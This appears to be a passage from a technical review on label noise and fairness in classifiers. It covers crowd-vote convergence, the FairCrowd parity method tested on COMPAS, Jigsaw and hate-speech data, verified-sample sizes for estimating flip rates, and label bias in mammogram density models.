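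If enough annotators are competent, the gap between groups in the majority's labels approaches the gap in the true labels as the crowd grows. For example, if competent annotators have at least a 70% chance of labeling any given person correctly, the majority vote converges on the truth as long as they make up more than about 71% of the crowd, even if all the others are always wrong. Adding annotators does not help if most of them misjudge the same group.

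Singer and colleagues' method, FairCrowd, takes the estimated probability that each case is positive and sets a separate cut-off for each group to satisfy demographic parity. Where many cases share the same probability, it decides some of them at random. They tested it on three datasets:

- Crowd Judgment: 1,000 COMPAS defendants, each assessed by 20 people who predicted whether the defendant would reoffend.
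- Jigsaw: 5,000 online comments that raters had assessed for toxicity.
- Measuring Hate Speech: 50,000 social media comments.

On the first two, FairCrowd achieved higher F1 scores than an earlier method that flips labels to reach parity, especially when the allowed gap was small. On the third, the two methods' scores were closer. Enforcing parity usually lowered the F1 score, but it made little difference for majority votes on Crowd Judgment. The test still uses recorded outcomes as the ground truth for COMPAS, and FairCrowd enforces parity whether or not the true rates are equal.

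### How large a verified sample must be

The most direct way around the identification problem is to check some labels. Tjandra and Wiens (2023), in *Leveraging an Alignment Set in Tackling Instance-Dependent Label Noise*, use a small set of people whose recorded and true labels are both known, for example because a clinician has reviewed their charts. The set must include both correct and incorrect labels. Their method uses this set to learn which kinds of records tend to be mislabeled, then trains on all the data with weights that reflect those patterns. Unlike methods that use one pair of noise rates per group, it can handle errors that depend on a person's features.

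There is little evidence on how many labels someone has to check, and the number depends on the purpose. The study of health costs discussed earlier found that 1,024 patients were enough to choose between candidate labels. For their best results, Zhang and colleagues used correct labels for a fifth of each dataset just to choose the settings.

To estimate a flip rate of 30% to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about 320 truly positive people from each group. If a fifth of each group is truly positive, the auditor must check about 1,600 people in each. An error of 5 points can still change the corrected TPR substantially. In the earlier example of a group with a measured TPR of 62%, raising the assumed flip rate from 30% to 35% moved the implied TPR from 80% to 90%.

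Directly estimating a TPR of 80% from the same 320 people would be accurate to within about 4 points. For an audit, testing the classifier on the verified sample is therefore better than using the sample to correct measurements made on noisy labels.

A verified sample may repair only part of the damage that label errors do in training. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) trained classifiers of breast density on mammograms from three makes of scanner, with label errors in one make at a time. When the errors affected the most common make and the cut-off was also chosen with biased labels, the TPR for that make fell to 52%, and the TPRs for the other two fell too. Choosing the cut-off with correct labels prevented almost all of this loss. But when the errors affected one of the less common makes, the TPR for that make fell even when the cut-off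 was chosen with correct labels. The network could distinguish the makes, so it had probably learned to reproduce the errors for that make, which a single cut-off for all makes cannot correct.

Parikh and colleagues use this kind of separation between groups to correct image segmentation without any verified labels. Someone must still correctly identify which group has the cleaner labels.
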